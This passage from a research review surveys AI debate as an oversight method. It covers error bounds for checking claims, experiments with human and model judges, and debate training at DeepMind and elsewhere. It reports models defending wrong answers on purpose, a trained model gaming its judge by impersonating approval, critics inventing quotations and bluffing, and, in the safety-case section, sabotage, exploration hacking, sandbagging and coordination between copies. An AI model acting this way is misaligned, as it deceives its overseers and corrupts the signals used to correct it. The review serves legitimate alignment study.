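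- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- 1 − *c* is the highest chance that the person carries out the check wrongly.

In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake, so its chance of passing a round is at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/*q̄*, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%. Zhang and colleagues proved that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

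A true claim has to pass every round. If an honest model answers adequately with probability at least *a* per round, and a claim is accepted after *K* passed checks, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least (*ac*)*ᴷ*. More checks therefore protect better against lies but give a true claim more chances to fail.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with matrix multiplication. They suppose a reviewer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones.

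| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices by hand once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Run Freivalds' test five times | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five tests meet both targets. Multiplying by hand would catch every error if the reviewer made no mistakes, but it gives the reviewer more chances to make them. The reviewer's error rates in this example are assumptions, and nobody has measured them in people.

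The method works less well when each check covers only a small part of the claim. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it correctly 90% of the time. A schedule that violates one requirement can pass a round with probability up to 99.1%, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%. The guaranteed chance that a schedule with no violations passes all 332 checks is then only 0.9³³², which is effectively zero.

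An obfuscated argument with one false leaf among 1,024 would also be unlikely to pass. But even if a person could check every leaf with 99.9% reliability, acceptance would take about 3,070 passed checks, and an honest argument of the same size would have a guaranteed chance of less than 5% of passing them all. This is again a failure of completeness. The calculation also assumes that a person can check every leaf, but a person could not check a leaf that said a 617-digit number has no factor in a certain range.

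Follow-up questions can help, as long as the organiser still draws some requirements at random from a list fixed before the conversation. The guarantee depends only on the chance that such a draw exposes an error. If the questioner instead chooses every question based on the model's previous answers, *q* is unknown and there is no guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues also studied conversations with a second language model as the verifier, without random draws or an evidence threshold. In one test on difficult science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of 198. Haiku accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep its defence convincing. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet tried to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers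 without a change and 25% of its right ones.

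## What happens when people and models play these games

The theorems about debate leave experiments to test whether judges decide better after a debate than without one, whether training brings debaters to the equilibrium the theorems describe, and whether models trained to win will make obfuscated arguments. Most research has addressed the first question. Training experiments with capable models date from 2026, and the evidence on obfuscated arguments still comes from the physics debates at OpenAI.

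Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018, using images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Their judge was a program that guessed the digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them, one defending the right digit and the other a wrong one. Later studies mostly used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies. In 2022, short debates did not help human judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that when only the debaters could read the passage, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues extended this to debates between language models in 2024. But Zachary Kenton and others found that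 debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A debater can help a judge by quoting a passage the judge can't see, or by pointing out a flaw in an argument the judge can already read. The second kind of help is closer to what the theorems are about, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested it. A proposer wrote a program for a competition problem or solved a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few grids and applies it to a new one. A critic running on the same model as the proposer chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies in which the proposer argued alone.

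The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages their scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 37.5%.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
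| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The first figure depends partly on how the judge's instructions are worded, and it fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used simpler ones. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because a judge that approves a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

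Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases under consultancy. Once a critic had spoken, it did so in only 16–31% of cases and otherwise summarised the disagreement.

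Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers could not separate these two conditions from general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 rewrite by the same three researchers, adds mathematics problems and describes the result as a minimum ability below which a judge gains nothing from debate. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had suspected such a threshold for human judges.

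Longer debates brought no further benefit. In the pairs where the critic helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94–99% of the time. The judge could check the critic's first objection directly, so there was little dispute left for further rounds to narrow.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft, and wrote a true and a false statement for each of 100 subtopics. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, one assigned to each statement, with three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 participants chose a statement before the session and again afterwards. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about the subject to see whether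 debate corrected the false beliefs.

| What participants saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and last rows were statistically significant. In the first row, 38 of the 92 people answered correctly before the debate and 53 did afterwards. Guessing would give 46 correct answers on average, and 53 or more about 9% of the time. So debate clearly improved these people's answers, but the experiment is weaker evidence that they ended up doing better than chance.

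Across the debate and group-discussion conditions combined, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate gave the right verdict 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. A developer could use confidence to discard doubtful verdicts, though the 85% threshold discarded almost three-quarters of all verdicts. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, but combining separate votes did.

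Debate made some model judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite statistically significant.

The researchers also gave some model judges true or false initial beliefs and had them deliberate in panels. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of several different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Panels, like majority votes, seem to work better when their members don't share the same errors.

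These results don't contradict those of Elasky and colleagues, because the tasks differ in what a judge can check. A model can test an objection to a computer program by working through an example, but it can't tell from a transcript whether the United States had a market for supersonic flights in the 1970s, so it has to decide which debater to believe. Assigning sides may also matter, since it required one debater in every session to defend a falsehood. The 2018 rules avoid this by not assigning sides.

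### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

None of these debaters had been trained on the judges' verdicts. Training is a harder test because it rewards anything that sways the judge, true or not. An early attempt found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first successful attempt, in which judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. But these experiments assigned the debaters their answers, so they could not show whether training makes a model give right answers more often.

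Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the debater choose. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. At Google DeepMind, the researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. Each round went as follows:

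1. Alice solves a problem and shows her solution.
2. Bob, a copy of the same model, writes a critique of limited length.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder.

The researchers compared this with training Alice against the judge alone and with training her on the true answers. They used the true answers to measure accuracy in every case, but only the last method used them as a reward.

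| What determined Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| The true answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the last column more important. Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that gets worse with further training is dangerous even if its peak is high.

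Without Bob, Alice learned to earn reward from the judge by adding comments in the voice of the judge or of an opponent, as if someone had already approved her solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments like these. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice did not learn to add such comments, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

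Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited him to between 50 and 150 words. Within that limit he pointed out steps Alice really had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. In some runs they instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did, because he was rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the debaters. They acknowledge that a word limit can also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

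In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they can tolerate some of this. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first response. Bob's job is to attack that response as hard as he can, whether or not it is correct, so the protocol may still be working even if he sometimes lies. This is a more modest aim than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped that telling the truth would be the best strategy for both debaters.

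In a concurrent experiment with easier competition problems and a smaller judge, Alice's accuracy rose with training, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates it would first agree that a solution was correct, then condemn it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet Alice could still improve because correct solutions only had to be accepted more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution is four times as likely to be rewarded, even though the judge rejects 80% of the correct ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of these problems, and that the experimenters had restricted its reasoning to make room for improvement.

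A reply from Alice sometimes helped the judge resist Bob. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by limiting it to fifty words with no hidden reasoning, Bob began inventing quotations and bluffing. When Alice could reply to him, her accuracy recovered almost to its level with the normal judge and no reply. The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge.

### Whether the opponent has to learn

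The theorems assume that Bob gives something close to his best reply, so a stronger Bob should force Alice to be more accurate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for this effect without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof problems, it sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. That is about 52,500 texts per problem, at a cost of roughly $500. A weaker model scored every line of the debate.

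The researchers then crudely imitated training Alice by picking the solution the judge liked best out of 20, and training Bob by picking the critique that lowered her score most. On the programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Using the strongest critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference.

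Kenton and colleagues found the reverse in their preliminary runs, where critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Selecting the best of 20 samples cannot produce behaviour that the model almost never shows, whereas training for thousands of steps gives Alice time to find whatever a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment's researchers make a similar point about their own result and regard the question as open. If further work shows that a fixed critic is enough, training debaters against each other would take more compute for little benefit, and the theorems about equilibrium would matter less in practice.

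### Whether training settles down

Barnes and colleagues worried that debaters who can question each other's copies might keep adapting to each other's strategies in an endless cycle. Kenton and colleagues checked for this in their simpler game by matching each version of Alice and Bob against versions of the other from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither clearly gained on the other, and the researchers saw no sign of cycling.

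A game that has settled may still be far from the equilibrium in a theorem. This test compares neighbouring versions of the same two players, so it would not detect a winning strategy that neither had found. The researchers also could not explain why accuracy levelled off below what training on true answers achieved. Their game has no subclaims or recursion, so the theorems about decomposed arguments do not apply to it.

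Guan and Hou trained Llama language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, a recursive protocol, using questions from QuALITY. Each debate was about whether a given answer was correct, and a much stronger model stood in for the human judge at the end.

Neither debater learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. Training also hardly changed the prover. The larger models did no better, and 120 rounds of training took four days for the 8-billion-parameter version. In one published debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%.

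Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because incentives that favour honesty at equilibrium need not give gradient-based training a path to that equilibrium. Their experiment gives little support to this reasonable worry, which Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had raised a year earlier. The training schedule updated the prover only once every five rounds, or at most about 20 times in the 100 rounds of the main run. The prover may have barely changed simply because it had too little training.

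The models were also too weak for the theorem to apply, because a model whose subclaims don't relate to the question meets neither the provability condition nor the stability condition. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow trees among their limitations, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that scale was not the cause. They propose teaching the estimator to give sensible probabilities and checking that the prover can split claims coherently before letting the two compete. That experiment would be much more informative with a model as capable as the one at DeepMind.

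### Nobody has measured obfuscation in trained models

No published study appears to have measured whether trained debaters produce obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou didn't test for them, and their models failed before the question could arise. Elasky and colleagues write that the concern "does not directly apply" to their protocol. Their judge sees a complete solution, and nobody has to choose which branch of a long argument to dispute. The same is true of the DeepMind game. These experiments avoid the problem by using arguments short enough to read in full, so they provide no evidence about how common it would be in longer ones.

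The judge hacking in these experiments is a different failure from the obfuscated arguments problem. When Alice impersonates the judge or Bob invents a quotation, the opponent can see exactly what is wrong, but the judge doesn't. A better judge would fix this but would not help an opponent who cannot find the error in an obfuscated argument.

One result from Kenton and colleagues comes closer. They froze Alice's solutions and used the true answers to train Bob on two separate tasks. He learned to label each solution right or wrong accurately, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A debater who knows an answer is wrong but can't get the judge to agree is in the same position as the honest debaters in the physics puzzles. However, the researchers suspect that the slow improvement came from a judge that was hard to persuade or from noisy feedback, and they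 did not report whether Bob could locate the mistakes in the solutions he correctly labelled wrong.

Researchers could easily measure this by collecting wrong solutions that win debates, telling Bob that the answer is wrong, and recording how often he can name the faulty step. If he usually can, the judge is the limiting factor. If he often can't, but a strong solver given much more time can, the solutions have the property that Barnes and Christiano described. Competition mathematics may be a poor test, however, because Bob can often solve the problem himself. Guan and Hou suggest using deep trees with deliberately hidden flaws, in which some branches take much more work to check than others.

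### What debate would have to guarantee

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined such an argument for an AI system trained by debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by faking results that make a later system look safe.

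The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, works for perhaps 12 hours, returns something like a scientific paper, and is then reset. A separate copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run any code. The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
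3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. The few errors that remain cannot add up to a disaster.

Debate is meant to establish the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare the real debate with an imaginary process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. They assume that this process would mostly reach the truth, and debate should give the same answers with a tiny fraction of the work. An obfuscated argument contains an error that the full process would expose but the debate does not, so the two can give different answers. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate to solve this problem, so it also relied on the stability condition.

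Even the full process could miss a phrase whose meaning changes between branches, like Alice's "between 5 and 10". Cross-examination catches this, but prover-estimator debate, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, does not. They hope someone will combine the two.

Training would use a model that imitates human judges, so the company has to show both that people judge the final subclaims well and that the model copies them faithfully. Random mistakes should average out, but systematic ones would remain. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They restrict the agent to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expect moral and emotional biases to matter less. But Liu and colleagues' detective stories also concerned matters of fact, and rhetoric swayed the judges even though they earned a bonus for right answers.

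An agent might behave well in training and differently in use, so the company would keep training it while it works by debating its actions, under the same rewards as before. Before anyone relied on a finished paper, the company would train a checking version of the model to debate the paper several times, and would discard the paper unless it passed every time.

This approach only works in low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions do little harm, because retraining comes after the mistake. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and gets 0.1% of them wrong, or one per run on average. If errors were independent, about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. But an agent that wanted to cause harm could behave perfectly for 99 runs and make 100 errors in the next, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues reset the agent between runs to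 make this kind of planning harder, but they note that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. A model that understood this could avoid certain strategies to keep training from strengthening them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, Bob might know a strong objection to a false claim and never raise it. Alice would keep winning with the claim, the scores would level off, and training would appear to have reached equilibrium. Both debaters are usually the same model, so they could hold back in compatible ways.

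Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, but say that nobody yet knows how to get it. One of their ideas is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably had no strong reply left to find. But if Bob was holding back before, he might keep doing so. Another idea is to take many samples from a model the company trusts and check whether the best one earns more than the trained debaters do.

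Experiments so far have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test because a model that is only following an instruction has no goal of its own to protect. Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained small models that had learned, or been told, to underperform on certain subjects, and found that weak judges and longer debates both slowed the models' recovery.

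Buhl and colleagues did not think their argument was strong given the techniques available in 2025. DeepMind's results give some support to the claim about training, though for a much simpler game than the one in their sketch. The sketch also listed as an open question whether obfuscated arguments emerge in practice, and there has been no progress on that question since.
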